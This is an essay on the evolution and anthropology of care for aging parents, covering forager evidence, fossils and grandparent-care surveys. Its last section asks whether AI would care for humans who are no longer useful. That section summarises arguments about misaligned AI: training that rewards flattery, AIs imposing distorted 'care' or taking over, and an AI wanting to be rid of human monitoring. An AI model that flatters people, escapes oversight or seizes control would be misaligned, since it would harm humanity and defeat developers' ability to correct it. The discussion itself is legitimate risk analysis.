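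Ache and Tsimane families also need help at different stages. Hooper and colleagues report that young Ache families produce more than they eat, while families with parents in their forties and fifties tend to run short. They suggest this is because Ache couples have fewer children early on, or because older Ache adults produce less. Grown Ache children would then have reason to help parents who are still raising younger siblings, and could expect less food from them later.

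### Work that needs little strength

An old person who can't dig or hunt can still do a lot in camp. *Aging in Primitive Societies* (Simmons, 1962), which drew on the author's survey of 71 peoples, from foragers to farmers, reports that old people kept the fire going, guarded the food stores, mended tools and shelters, and looked after small children while others were out. Old Polar Eskimo women who were too feeble to travel tanned leather and shredded caribou sinew with their worn teeth. In a Chippewa household, an old man sat up at night to tend the fire, and carved ladles and pipe stems by day. Inca law required people unfit for other work to scare birds and rodents from the fields.

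Old people's knowledge is also useful. Where nobody can write, an old woman's memory may be the only record of who is related to whom or where people found water in a bad drought. Megan Biesele and Nancy Howell described old people among the !Kung as the main storytellers and stewards of rights to water and wild food. Eric Schniter and his colleagues found that older Tsimane adults knew more traditional stories than younger people and told them more often, and that people learned them mainly from older relatives of their own sex, especially grandparents. Schniter's team suggests that storytelling gives people a useful role after they have lost their advantage in getting food.

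In some societies the old were paid for what they knew. *Cultural Transmission, Technology, and Treatment of the Elderly* (Baker and Jacobsen 2024) takes several examples from Simmons's survey. Old Navajo were paid for their knowledge of magic songs and charms, and old medicine men among the Pomo of California and the Lengua of South America charged fees for important rites. The Ju/'hoansi (also known as the !Kung) believe that some old people can heal because long experience lets them handle mystical forces safely.

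These services extend the years in which a parent is useful, but they support the return explanation less than they seem to, because a healer treats the whole camp and a man who settles quarrels keeps the peace for everyone. If a daughter feeds her mother so that she can keep healing, the neighbours benefit as much as the daughter's children do. The daughter's family gains more than others only if patients pay or if the mother treats her own grandchildren first.

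Knowledge is also a limited reason to keep an old parent alive, because people retain it after the teacher dies. Once a boy has learned from his grandfather where peccaries feed, keeping the old man alive helps the boy only if there is more to learn or if a rare event calls for something nobody else remembers. A grandmother who minds a toddler, by contrast, has to be there every day. An old person with dementia can neither provide such knowledge nor look after a child.

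Some kinds of knowledge can even endanger old people. In *Status of Older People*, Sokolovsky summarises statistical comparisons of many societies and reports that old people fared better where they ran affairs or gave advice. Supernatural powers did not reliably protect them, and those believed to have the power to transform things or people risked being accused of witchcraft.

### Parents who become helpless

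Parents who can do none of this work are a harder test of the return explanation. Simmons had reports that about a third of the 71 peoples he studied customarily killed some of their old people. Sokolovsky describes a later study by the anthropologist Anthony Glascock, who found that about a fifth of a worldwide sample of societies killed old people and 84 percent had some form of unsupportive treatment. Such treatment can be much milder than killing or abandonment, so the 84 percent doesn't mean that most societies let their old people die.

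Glascock found that the same society often supported some old people and treated others harshly, because people distinguished between those who could still function, whom he called intact, and the decrepit, who struggled with even basic tasks. People most often hastened the deaths of the decrepit. Glascock and Susan Feinman had found that societies usually begin to call people old when their social or economic role changes, and rarely because they are ill or senile, so most people called old were still intact. A visitor could therefore accurately report that a village honoured its elders without noticing how it treated the few who were decrepit.

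This is what we would expect if care depended on usefulness. But decrepit people also need much more care than intact ones. A woman who can't walk has to be carried, fed and cleaned, and in a group that moves often, carrying her may mean leaving a child or a load of food behind. Her children might abandon her because she is no longer any help, or because they can't carry her, however much they want to keep her.

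Simmons thought that people originally abandoned the old out of necessity. Wandering groups that had to leave someone behind commonly left water, food, fuel and a lighted fire. Many old people reportedly urged their relatives to go, explaining that they had once left their own parents behind. Abandonment generally declined as conditions improved.

This decline is a poor test of whether usefulness matters, because settling down changes several things at once. Settled farmers don't have to carry their old people anywhere. They also have light work for them, such as weeding, spinning or watching the crops, and Simmons found that the old had their best chances of useful work among settled farmers. Farmers may also own land and animals that their children hope to inherit. So if farmers treat the frail better than foragers do, the reason could be mobility, food, usefulness or property.

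Property can protect a parent who contributes no work. Simmons noted that keeping property takes little strength because other members of the society enforce ownership. Among the Samburu, cattle herders in Kenya, men in their fifties and early sixties hold great power through their herds, their large households and their supposed ability to call on ancestors to curse the young, according to Sokolovsky. Samburu widows, who lack such property, are not allowed to remarry, and they suffer materially and socially. An old widow may do more for her grandchildren than a rich man of the same age does for his, but she has less to give or withhold.

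To separate usefulness from the other causes, researchers would need to compare people who need the same amount of care, such as an old man who can't walk but carves tools and teaches, and an old man who can't walk and has dementia. It would also help to compare the old with disabled young adults. If a group abandons anyone who can't keep up, whether they are 25 or 75, then mobility mostly explains how it treats the old. The large surveys do not make these comparisons.

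### Reports of killing and what they can show

The difference between Simmons's third and Glascock's fifth is unsurprising because both figures depend on what travellers, missionaries and anthropologists happened to write down. Some reports are only a few sentences long. A society is counted if one author mentions the custom, whether people killed an old person every winter or once in living memory. The custom may also have gone unseen in societies where no author mentions it.

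These surveys count the societies that kill the old, but to judge filial care we need to know how many helpless people each society kills and how many it nurses. Suppose one society kills five of every 100 people who become helpless and nurses the other 95, while another kills 80 and nurses 20. The surveys would count both as societies that kill the old. Without the number nursed, we can't tell whether helpless parents were usually or rarely killed.

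What people say about their customs may also differ from what they do. In stories from eastern Serbia, families killed their old parents with an axe or a stick in front of the whole village, but the practice is known mainly as a legend. The anthropologist Harriet Rosenberg found that old Ju/'hoansi often complained loudly that nobody looked after them, even when their relatives were looking after them well. She thought that complaining reminded everyone of their duty to share.

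Simmons clearly underestimated how many people in the past lived to old age. He believed that in early times no more than 3 or 4 percent reached 50, but among the foragers whose deaths Gurven and Kaplan compiled, 36 percent of newborns reached 45. If old people were ten times as common as he thought, caring for them was a much more ordinary part of life, and he was wrong to think that they gained respect simply because they were rare.

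Simmons wrote that few people reached the stage other societies called "overaged" or "the sleeping period", and that almost none lasted long in it. He was probably right about how briefly people stayed helpless, because without antibiotics or hospitals, pneumonia or an infected sore would soon kill someone who couldn't move. This fits the pattern assumed earlier, in which a parent is useful for many years and helpless for few. It also means people had fewer occasions to show whether they would look after a helpless parent for long.

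People who kill an old person may still care about them. Simmons quotes a 1916 account of the Labrador Eskimo, who treated the old with great respect and usually killed them only at their request. People regarded the act as proof of devotion, and believed that those who died this way went to live near the northern lights, where they played football with a walrus head. In some societies, relatives wanted to give up the custom before the old did. However, Simmons found reports that such a death was an honour in only about half of the societies that killed the old. Consent is also hard to judge, since an old man who knows that food is running out may ask to die because he sees that others expect it.

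### The Ache and the !Kung

The Ache and the !Kung both lived by hunting and gathering, but they treated old people very differently. An Ache man told Hill and Hurtado that he used to kill old women, including his own aunts, when they grew weak. Others were left behind when the group moved. The Ache also had elderly babysitters, so they seem to have supported old people who did light work, but might kill or abandon them when they could not keep up.

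The !Kung looked after frail old people. Biesele and Howell wrote in a 1981 chapter, quoted by Garay and colleagues, that among the !Kung "old people are highly valued and respected". The two anthropologists added that someone without a spouse, children or other close relatives to provide care might be unlikely to survive into old age. A textbook chapter, *Aging and the Elderly*, describes old people among the San, the wider group that includes the !Kung, as respected and happy to live with their relatives. But some became a burden, especially those whose children had died and who had to live with other people.

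Frail !Kung elders seem to have depended on close relatives, especially their own children. If they had lived mainly on general respect for age, a childless old man would have been nearly as safe as a father of five, and if they had lived mainly on payment for healing and stories, a childless healer would have done well. Both attachment and an evolved tendency to support one's parents would produce this pattern. But the evidence for it is Biesele and Howell's informed opinion, and a comparison of death rates among old people with and without living children would be much stronger.

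The reason the Ache and the !Kung differed is less clear. Old Ache women brought in little food, so their families lost less when they died. But the Ache also moved camp almost every day through dense forest, whereas !Kung groups stayed longer in one place, often near permanent water. An Ache woman with a bad hip therefore had to walk almost every morning, when a !Kung woman could have rested by the fire for weeks. Both explanations, usefulness and mobility, predict that the Ache would be harsher, so the contrast doesn't favour either.

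Settled societies can neglect frail old people too. Judith Barker studied Niue, a Polynesian island where people farm and don't have to carry anyone between camps. Healthy old people there had respect and influence, but Barker found that others often neglected the decrepit, whom they saw as already partly ghosts. *The Perception and Experience of Aging*, a section of the textbook chapter that covers the San, cites her work in describing how some societies abuse the frailest old people, leave them to die or expect them to kill themselves. Mobility can't explain the neglect on Niue, but loss of usefulness or fear of ghosts could.

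### Fossils of people who survived injury

Bones can in principle show whether people cared for the helpless before written records. A skull about 1.8 million years old from Dmanisi in Georgia has only one tooth. Bone had filled in the other sockets, so its owner must have lived for some years without being able to chew properly. David Lordkipanidze and his colleagues described the skull in 2005 and suggested that others might have helped this individual. They also noted that someone without teeth could have eaten soft food such as marrow and brains.

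Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man found in a cave in Iraq, had survived a blow that probably blinded his left eye. His right arm was withered and missing its lower part, and a damaged leg would have made him limp. In 2017 Erik Trinkaus and Sébastien Villotte reported that bony growths in his ears had probably left him seriously deaf. He still lived into his forties or so, which was old for a Neanderthal. It's hard to imagine him surviving among large predators without any help.

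The third well-known case, the Neanderthal man from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France, is weaker. He had bad arthritis and had lost many teeth, and for decades people imagined that companions chewed his food for him. In 1985 the anthropologist Neil Tappen re-examined the jaws and argued that the man had enough teeth to chew with for most of his life.

David DeGusta has made the most damaging objection to inferring care from survival with a disability. Wild apes and monkeys sometimes survive for years with severe injuries or few teeth, although nobody feeds them. Survival therefore does not show that others kept an individual alive. The objection is stronger for people with missing teeth, who could pound their food or choose soft food, than for a man like Shanidar 1, who had several serious disabilities at once.

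Even definite evidence that Neanderthals cared for the injured would be weak evidence of care for parents who were no longer useful. Shanidar 1 seems to have been hurt long before he died, perhaps when he was young, so he may have been nursed by parents or companions who could reasonably have expected him to recover. Injuries of this kind are common where people live off the land. The Machiguenga lose an average of three weeks' work a year to cuts from a bamboo-like cane, and a group that abandoned everyone who was laid up would soon have no one left. After he healed, Shanidar 1 may have watched the children or kept the fire, as old people do in many societies. And if other injured Neanderthals were left to die, their unhealed bones would look much like those of people who had died despite good care.

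### Teaching children to support the old

Simmons accepted that parents might care for their children by instinct, but saw "no evidence at all" that a similar instinct makes people look after their parents. He thought children instead learn to support the old because the old and their allies teach, persuade and sometimes force them to.

Many foraging peoples have food taboos based on the belief that certain foods are dangerous to anyone but the old. Baker and Jacobsen mention ostrich eggs among the Ju/'hoansi and reindeer milk among the Chukchee of Siberia. On Pukapuka in the Cook Islands, the old controlled the distribution of food and could keep the fat and organs for themselves. Simmons noticed that many of the forbidden foods were tasty and that old people often used the taboos to their own advantage. Old people can eat these foods whether or not they do anything useful, as long as the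 young believe in the taboo and someone brings them the food.

Baker and Jacobsen built an economic model of how such customs might persist. In the simplest version, adults in middle age can use some of their income to teach their children to enjoy giving to the old. Those children later give a fixed share of what they have. Teaching is worthwhile if people expect to earn little when they are old:

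income in old age / income in middle age ≤ (1 + n)η(1 − δ) / [(1 − δ)^(−1/β) − 1]

- n is population growth per generation.
- η is the share of their remaining income that people who were taught to give will pass on to the old.
- δ is the share of income that teaching uses up.
- β is how much people in middle age care about their own old age.

Suppose the population is stable, children learn to give a tenth, and β is 0.5. If teaching uses 5 percent of income, parents will teach unless they expect to earn more than 88 percent as much in old age as in middle age. If teaching uses 20 percent, that threshold falls to 14 percent.

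Income in old age includes anything old people earn by being useful. The model therefore predicts that people will teach respect for the old where old people can do little for themselves, whereas the return explanation predicts the most support where they can do a lot. The model also gives a reason why support might continue after old people stop being useful, since a person who has learned to enjoy giving will give regardless of what the receiver can do.

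The model is still not an alternative account of evolution, because the people in it aim for a comfortable life rather than as many descendants as possible. Teaching and giving both use resources that could have fed children, so families that did neither might have grown faster, and Baker and Jacobsen don't ask what would have stopped those families from replacing the rest. The model also assumes that all old people earn the same, so it can't show whether children would abandon a mother who had just become bedridden.

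People could have a natural inclination to care for their parents and still teach respect for them. They also teach children to be kind to their brothers and sisters, and condemn mothers who neglect their babies. Teaching may strengthen a tendency that would otherwise be too weak when food is short. But the variation between societies suggests that any inherited tendency leaves a great deal to circumstances and custom.

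Present customs are a product of recent history as well as evolution. Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan (2014) write in *Social and Economic Underpinnings of Human Biodemography* that living populations are not "frozen relics of the past". When the San lost their land and stopped hunting and gathering, for instance, their old people lost status, perhaps because nobody needed their knowledge any more. That change took a few decades, far too little time for evolution, so respect for old people can fall with their usefulness for purely social reasons.

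The evidence supports a moderate version of the return explanation. Old people who can work or teach are generally safe, and those who can do neither are most at risk of neglect, abandonment and killing. But support doesn't reliably stop when the help stops. The !Kung looked after frail relatives, Tsimane children give their oldest mothers far more food than they get back, and even groups that left people behind often left them a fire and something to eat. The burden of caring for someone who can't walk explains the harshest treatment at least as well as the loss of their help does. We can't yet say what share of helpless parents were cared for until they died. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same parents as they grew weaker and record what each child gave them before and after the parents could no longer help.

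## Whether grandparents who give childcare receive more support later

Researchers have come closest to following parents in this way in surveys that return to the same families every few years. They ask older people which of their grown children they provide childcare for and, in later rounds, who helps them. If grown children help parents in return for their usefulness, grandparents who did more childcare should get more help later.

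In Europe, grandparents who help with grandchildren are more likely to get help from their adult children later in life, according to *Long-term care and reciprocity* by Brugiavini, Buia and colleagues. The paper reports that older adults help with grandchildren in about four out of ten households. Brugiavini and colleagues treat the childcare as the cause of the later help, but the link could have other explanations.

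### Repayment, close families and short journeys

The children may be repaying the childcare. But some families are also closer than others, and people in close families help each other without keeping count. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 grandmothers belong to close families and 100 to distant ones. In close families, 60 percent of grandmothers mind the grandchildren, and 50 percent get help later, whether or not they minded them. In distant families, both figures are 20 percent. Of the 80 grandmothers who minded grandchildren, 34 get help later, or 43 percent. Of the 120 who didn't, 36 get help, or 30 percent. Grandmothers who gave childcare are more likely to get help, even though none of the help in this example is repayment.

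Living nearby can also make both childcare and later support more likely. Geurts, van Tilburg and colleagues (2014), in *Child care by grandparents*, found that the probability of Dutch grandparents aged 58 to 68 caring for a daughter's children rose from 23 percent in 1992 to 41 percent in 2006, partly because travel times had fallen. A daughter who lives ten minutes away can easily leave her toddler with her mother and, twenty years later, bring her mother's shopping.

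Researchers can deal with distance by comparing children who live equally far from their parents. Emotional closeness is harder to adjust for, because childcare may itself bring a family closer. One solution is to compare the same person at different times. If a son helps his parents more after they start helping him than he did before, a lifelong difference in closeness between families can't be the reason. In a study of this kind, described in the population research magazine N-IUSSP under the title *Is support between parents and adult children reciprocal*, an increase in parents' support for children aged 25 to 45 did not systematically lead the children to support them more often later. This is evidence against quick repayment. However, parents of people that age often need little help, and the researchers point out that children may repay their parents when the parents are older and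 need more help.

Comparing brothers and sisters removes differences between families, as it would in studies of child survival. But a woman may have looked after the children of the daughter she got on with better, or of the one who lived next door, and that daughter might have given her more support later anyway.

### Grandparents who raise migrants' children

In rural China, many people leave their children with grandparents when they go to work in a city. The household registration system makes it hard to settle there permanently, and school and childcare are expensive for newcomers. In 2000, hardly any old villagers had pensions, so the grandparents needed their children's money.

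*Children's migration and the financial, social, and psychological well-being of older adults* (Cong, 2008) uses a survey of people aged 60 and over in villages around Chaohu, in Anhui province. Interviewers spoke to 1,715 people in 2001 and to 1,368 of them again in 2003. Cong's analysis covers 1,147 parents and their 4,101 children. The parents rated how often they looked after each child's children, from 0 (never) to 6 (all day), and reported how much money each child had given them in the past year.

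| | Sons in the parents' village in both years | Sons living elsewhere in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sons | 849 | 864 |
| Parents helped him with housework or personal care, 2001 | 29% | 11% |
| He or his wife gave parents such help, 2003 | 31% | 7% |
| He helped with farm work, 2003 | 26% | 8% |
| Childcare from parents, 2001 (0–6) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Typical gift of money to parents, 2003 | 83 yuan | 143 yuan |

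Distance clearly affects what people give. Parents and sons were much more likely to give each other practical help when the son lived in the village, while sons who lived elsewhere received more childcare and sent more money. A survey that covered only housework or only money would therefore give a misleading picture of how much migrants support their parents.

Cong adjusted for the money each child had already given in 2001, the parent's age, income, health and number of children, the child's age and education, and practical help in both directions. Among sons living elsewhere, each step up the childcare scale between 2001 and 2003 was associated with about 6 percent more money for the parent. A grandparent who went from no childcare to all-day childcare would get about 42 percent more, or only about 60 yuan a year (seven dollars at the time). Sons in the village gave no more money when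 their parents did more childcare. Sons who had recently come back to the village gave less, perhaps because they had failed to earn a living elsewhere.

Cong and Silverstein (2011), in *Intergenerational exchange between parents and migrant and nonmigrant sons in Rural China*, found the same contrast among 2,724 sons from this survey. They think grandparents have more bargaining power over a migrant, who would find it hard to replace them. That power may be limited. Jiang and Guo (2025), in *The Effect of Intergenerational Dependence on Family Status of Older Rural Migrants*, studied 726 older people who had themselves moved to cities, where many such migrants help to bring up grandchildren. They found that the older migrants' authority in the family declined when they and their children depended on each other. Cong also acknowledges that migrants may send the extra money to pay for the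 grandchildren's needs, not to reward the grandparents.

A more basic difficulty is that children may pay for childcare while it is going on, and stop when it ends. Cong's estimates can help separate this from repayment of earlier help. Let C₁ be childcare in 2001 and C₂ childcare in 2003. The model predicts the logarithm of a child's gift partly from:

b × C₁ + d × (C₂ − C₁) = (b − d) × C₁ + d × C₂

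The coefficient d measures the return on present childcare, and b − d measures the return on past childcare when present childcare is the same. For daughters, b is 0.013 and d is 0.076, so the return on past childcare is −0.063 per step. The table uses such estimates to compare grandparents who gave all-day care in one or both years with grandparents who gave none in either.

| Who gives the money | All-day care in 2001 only | All-day care in 2003 only | All-day care in both years |
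|---|---|---|---|
| All sons | +21% | +2% | +24% |
| Sons living elsewhere | −15% | +42% | +20% |
| Daughters | −31% | +58% | +8% |

Daughters and migrant sons seem to give their parents more while the parents are looking after their grandchildren. Grandparents who had stopped by 2003 got no more from them than grandparents who had never provided childcare, and possibly less. For sons as a whole, past childcare matters more than current childcare, but that estimate is not statistically significant.

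These figures are rough. The model assumes that childcare in 2001 mattered equally to all sons, wherever they lived. It also compares children who gave the same amount in 2001, so it would miss any repayment that had begun by then.

Migrants did seem to repay money their parents had given them. By the same calculation, a parent who gave a migrant son 100 yuan in 2001 and nothing in 2003 received about 29 percent more from him in 2003 than a parent who gave him nothing in either year. Cong regards such gifts as loans or investments because they help a son through the uncertain first months away.

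Cong and Silverstein (2011) later analysed the same survey in *Caring for grandchildren and intergenerational support in rural China* and found better evidence that sons repay childcare. They studied 4,791 parent-child pairs, adjusting for where each child lived and how close the parent felt to that child. Sons whose children had received more care in 2001 gave more money in 2003. Daughters gave more only when the care had increased, as in Cong's earlier results.

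Cong and Silverstein also looked at cases where parents cared for the children of a person's siblings. The person became emotionally closer to their parents, especially if she was a daughter, but didn't clearly give them more money. If people gave money simply because their families were close, we might expect them to give more in this case too. The extra money therefore seems to depend on help given to a person's own household, which fits repayment or payment better than general family closeness.

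### Help for parents who are failing

Two years is a short time to look for repayment. In *Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course*, Silverstein, Conroy and colleagues (2002) followed 501 Americans who had been adolescents or young adults in 1971. They compared the affection, time and money these people had received from their parents then with the support they gave their parents between 1985 and 1997. The study measured parents' help to their own children rather than care for grandchildren, but it still tests whether people repay help after a long gap.

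Children who had shared more activities with their parents in 1971 gave them more support on average. Those who had received more money increased their support faster over time. Silverstein and colleagues compare the money to an insurance policy, because it brought more support only if the parent lived long enough to need it. The result for shared activities could easily reflect family closeness, since a teenager who enjoys his father's company may still enjoy it at forty. The result for money is less open to this objection, although parents with money to give may also have had children who could later afford to help.

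Support also increased among children who had received none of these things early on, so repayment can't be the whole explanation. Parents' growing needs are another likely reason. In *Intergenerational support to aging parents* (2006), Silverstein, Gans and Yang measured how strongly 488 adult children from the same long-running study believed that children should support their parents. This belief had more influence on the support they gave when a parent's health declined. A dutiful son might do little more than other sons for a healthy mother, but much more once she was ill. Daughters acted on this belief more than sons did, though only towards mothers.

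The 2002 study also found that mothers who had been affectionate in 1971 received more support, particularly if they were now disabled and so less able to help in return. Someone who only wanted future childcare would instead favour the mothers most able to provide it.

The Anhui survey gives less support to the idea that children give more help to parents who need it more. In Cong's analysis, parents with more disabilities did not get noticeably more money than healthier parents, although poorer parents got slightly more than richer ones. Money may be the wrong thing to measure, since parents with disabilities may need physical care, such as help with bathing.

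### What a helpless parent can still expect

When a grandmother is still active and her daughter gives her money, we can't easily tell whether the daughter is repaying her for looking after the children last year or making sure she will do it next year. If the grandmother then has a severe stroke, her daughter still owes her for the past childcare but can't expect any more.

Researchers could separate these motives by comparing parents who can no longer help at all, such as two women of eighty with advanced dementia, one of whom looked after her grandchildren for ten years while the other lived abroad. If children support parents only to secure future help, neither woman would get any support. If they repay past help, the first would get more. If they respond to need, both would get the same. The American results suggest a mixture of repayment and response to need, whereas the gifts from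 Chinese migrants look more like payment for current childcare.

Cong quotes a saying from rural China: "Parents owe a son a wife, the son owes his parents a coffin". Parents who need a coffin can no longer help their son, so the obligation outlasts their usefulness and can protect them when they become helpless. But parents are expected to earn this support by paying for a son's wedding and helping him build a house. If they can't, people may excuse him for giving them nothing.

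These surveys are weak evidence about selection on our ancestors. The researchers did not measure whether people who supported their parents left more surviving descendants, and the circumstances are very recent. For example, a Chinese grandmother's bargaining power over a migrant son comes partly from government rules about where people may settle. A tendency to repay parents could have evolved because a parent who had helped so far would probably keep helping, but people can also learn to repay them.

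The surveys are much better evidence about immediate causes, since they record how living people treat their parents when circumstances change. But people's behaviour doesn't always reveal how they think about it. When researchers interviewed some of the Anhui families at length, most grandparents said looking after grandchildren was their responsibility. Their children felt some gratitude, but did not necessarily feel they owed their parents more money.

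## Whether humans who are no longer useful could count on care from AI

Some people hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will look after humans as grown children look after their old parents. Humans build AI systems and train them on human writing, so in a loose sense we are their parents. If AI came to do everything better than people can, humanity would be like a grandmother who needs care after a severe stroke and can no longer help her family. The return explanation then counts against the hope. If people came to care for their parents because parents gave help in return, AI may have no reason to care for people who can give it no help.

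### Filial piety in machines

In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, Nicolas Berggruen, the publisher of Noema magazine, calls AI systems our progeny because they reflect our culture, with its loves, fears and prejudices. He wants people to instil in them filial piety, the Confucian ideal of reverence for one's parents. Confucius taught that good children respect their parents as well as feed them, since people also feed dogs and horses. Berggruen wants AI to feel this respect for humanity as a whole. He hopes it would still turn to humans for wisdom and even love after deciding it could manage without them. He treats this as a matter of upbringing, but doesn't explain how anyone would train a machine to revere people.

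Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, think it is a mistake to hope that AI would care for humans who are no longer useful. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list the conditions that led humans to evolve care for their parents. Human children need many years of care. Our ancestors lived in groups, which helped them hunt, defend themselves and learn from one another. Grown children could help raise their brothers and sisters, and old people could mind grandchildren and pass on knowledge. People who cared for their parents therefore had more surviving relatives, and cultures that encouraged such care also did better. Yudkowsky and Soares think none of these conditions is likely to hold for AI.

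We can put a strict version of their argument in three steps.

1. Filial care evolved because it brought a return in surviving relatives.
2. Humans whom AI had outgrown could offer it no return.
3. Without a return, AI will not develop a disposition to care for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim. They think children's care for their parents depended on so many details of our history that we shouldn't expect it in AI, and that even an AI that met all the same conditions might turn out differently. But the strict version lets us check each step separately.

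### Care that outlasts its return

Filial care may well have evolved because parents helped their children in return, but nobody has proved it. Childhood attachment that lasted into adulthood could also explain much of this care. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, while very few species care for their parents. This suggests that filial care needs unusual conditions, but it doesn't show which ones. Long childhoods, group living and helpful old people all occur together in humans, so we can't tell from the human case which of them mattered.

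Even if care needed to bring some return at first, it might continue without one. Garay and colleagues suggest that an innate tendency to honour parents could persist after the conditions that favoured it have gone. By the same reasoning, an AI that already cared about people might go on caring after they had stopped contributing anything.

Inherited dispositions last partly because genes change slowly and people can't edit their own. A company can replace an AI model within months, and a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to change itself. Humans could count on care from AI only if that care survived each of these changes.

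### Training AI to care

An AI could also learn to care for people who had never given it anything. Developers shape AI systems mostly through gradient descent. A program produces an output, the developers' software scores it, and a calculation shows how to adjust the numbers inside the program to improve the score slightly. After very many adjustments, the program does what scores well, whether or not that benefits any relatives. Developers could reward kindness to someone who can do nothing in return, such as a confused old man who can't tell good advice from bad, and keep rewarding it for as long as they liked. Natural selection would tend to remove a disposition that left its carriers with fewer descendants, but gradient descent would not.

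Human parents can do something similar by teaching their children to enjoy giving to the old. So AI can come to care for people who give nothing in return, but developers may not be able to train the kind of care they want.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans who are no longer useful could count on care from AI. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured whatever led to more descendants but produced people who care about other things that used to go along with having descendants. They expect an AI trained to love its parents to end up, at best, with complicated correlates of filial responsibility. Filial care in humans may be an example of the same pattern, since people tend to care for whoever brought them up, related or not.

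Suppose developers score an AI on 1,000 conversations, and in 990 of them the answer that does the person most good is also the one that pleases the person most. An AI that aims only to please gets top marks on all 990, and so does one that aims at people's good, so only the other ten conversations can separate them. If the scorers like flattery too, training on those ten will favour the AI that aims to please.

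The difference could matter far more once the AI was powerful enough to act on its aims without anyone's approval. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one AI that keeps people alive against their will, and another that stops them from having children, makes the last generation fairly comfortable and takes the rest of the universe for itself. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, they add an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, and one that grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. They use these examples to illustrate how many kinds of care would be bad for us, and don't predict any of them.

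The comparison with natural selection has limits. Selection can't foresee or inspect its results, whereas developers can look for signs of distorted care and retrain the model. An AI also learns from a vast amount of writing about what people mean by care. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could understand exactly what people mean by filial responsibility while caring about its own, very different version. They are right that understanding is not enough, but how often training would go wrong depends on how well developers can detect errors before the AI becomes too powerful to correct, and nobody can estimate that from human evolution.

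Some people think humans might be safe if AI cared about us even slightly and sparing us took only a tiny share of its resources. A contributor quoted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* argues that humans care a little about what cows actually want, and don't kill them for trivial reasons. But people do kill cows in huge numbers for beef, so slight care protects the weak only when it requires almost no sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that it also has to be the right kind of care. They accept that developers could in principle build AI that cares in the right way, but think they are unlikely to do so while rushing to build superintelligence.

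### What people still contribute to AI

AI still needs humans, even to develop AI. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude performs. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 in 26 percent of this work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

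OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported similar results the same month. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves, working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the company's research staff. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out, this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a model. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

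These are the companies' own measurements, and they are hard to compare. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that both the extent of this automation and its eventual effects are uncertain. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to develop its own successor is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

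So humans have something to offer AI now, but they may have much less to offer later. The figures also measure how useful people are to the companies, not to an AI. A Tsimane grandfather who gives his grandchildren rice helps them directly, whereas much of what people do for AI systems is oversight. Each week, for instance, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers. An AI with aims that its developers didn't share would gain nothing from this supervision and might want to be rid of it. People also build the power stations and chip factories on which AI depends. Any AI could use this help, but only until machines can do the work as well.

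### Being useful and being worth keeping

Some economists expect people to remain useful even if AI becomes better than they are at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain when each specialises in the work for which it gives up least. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that people have limited time and AI has limited computing power. An AI that spends its computing power on one job can't use it for another, so it may gain by leaving some jobs to people.

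In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith also takes encouragement from history. After inflation, the typical American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, despite decades of automation. He suggests this may be because people keep inventing new tasks for humans.

The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI can do either 100 units of research or 50 equipment inspections in an hour of computing. A person can do five inspections an hour and no research. Those five inspections would take the AI a tenth of an hour, enough for 10 units of research, so it gains by leaving them to the person. But the person also needs food, heat and land. Suppose the resources that provide these for an hour could instead run the AI's computers for a twentieth of an hour. The last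 column of the table shows what happens if the AI becomes five times as productive.

| | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research it can do in an hour of computing | 100 | 500 |
| Inspections it can do instead | 50 | 250 |
| Computing time the person's five inspections save | 0.1 hours | 0.02 hours |
| Research it can do in the time saved | 10 | 10 |
| Research it gives up to support the person | 5 | 25 |
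| Net gain from keeping the person | 5 | −15 |

The person's work is worth as much to the improved AI as before, but the resources that keep the person alive are now five times as valuable for other purposes. The AI would still rather have a self-supporting person do the inspections than do them itself. But if it had to support the person, it would lose more than it gained. Families face the same problem with an old woman who digs up fewer tubers than she eats.

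Critics of the economic argument have made much the same point. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that we still keep horses, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law keeps wages above what people need to live. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes Smith's concession that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks governments would prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. He may be right, but then people would survive because governments protected them, regardless of the value of their work.

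*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are less replaceable than horses, because their abilities differ enough from AI's for the two to specialise and trade. It adds that humans will control the wealth that AI creates. If they do, they could live on the income from what they own without being useful. Property protected some frail old people in the same way, but only because other members of their society enforced their property rights. If AI ran the courts and the police, humans would keep their property only as long as AI respected it.

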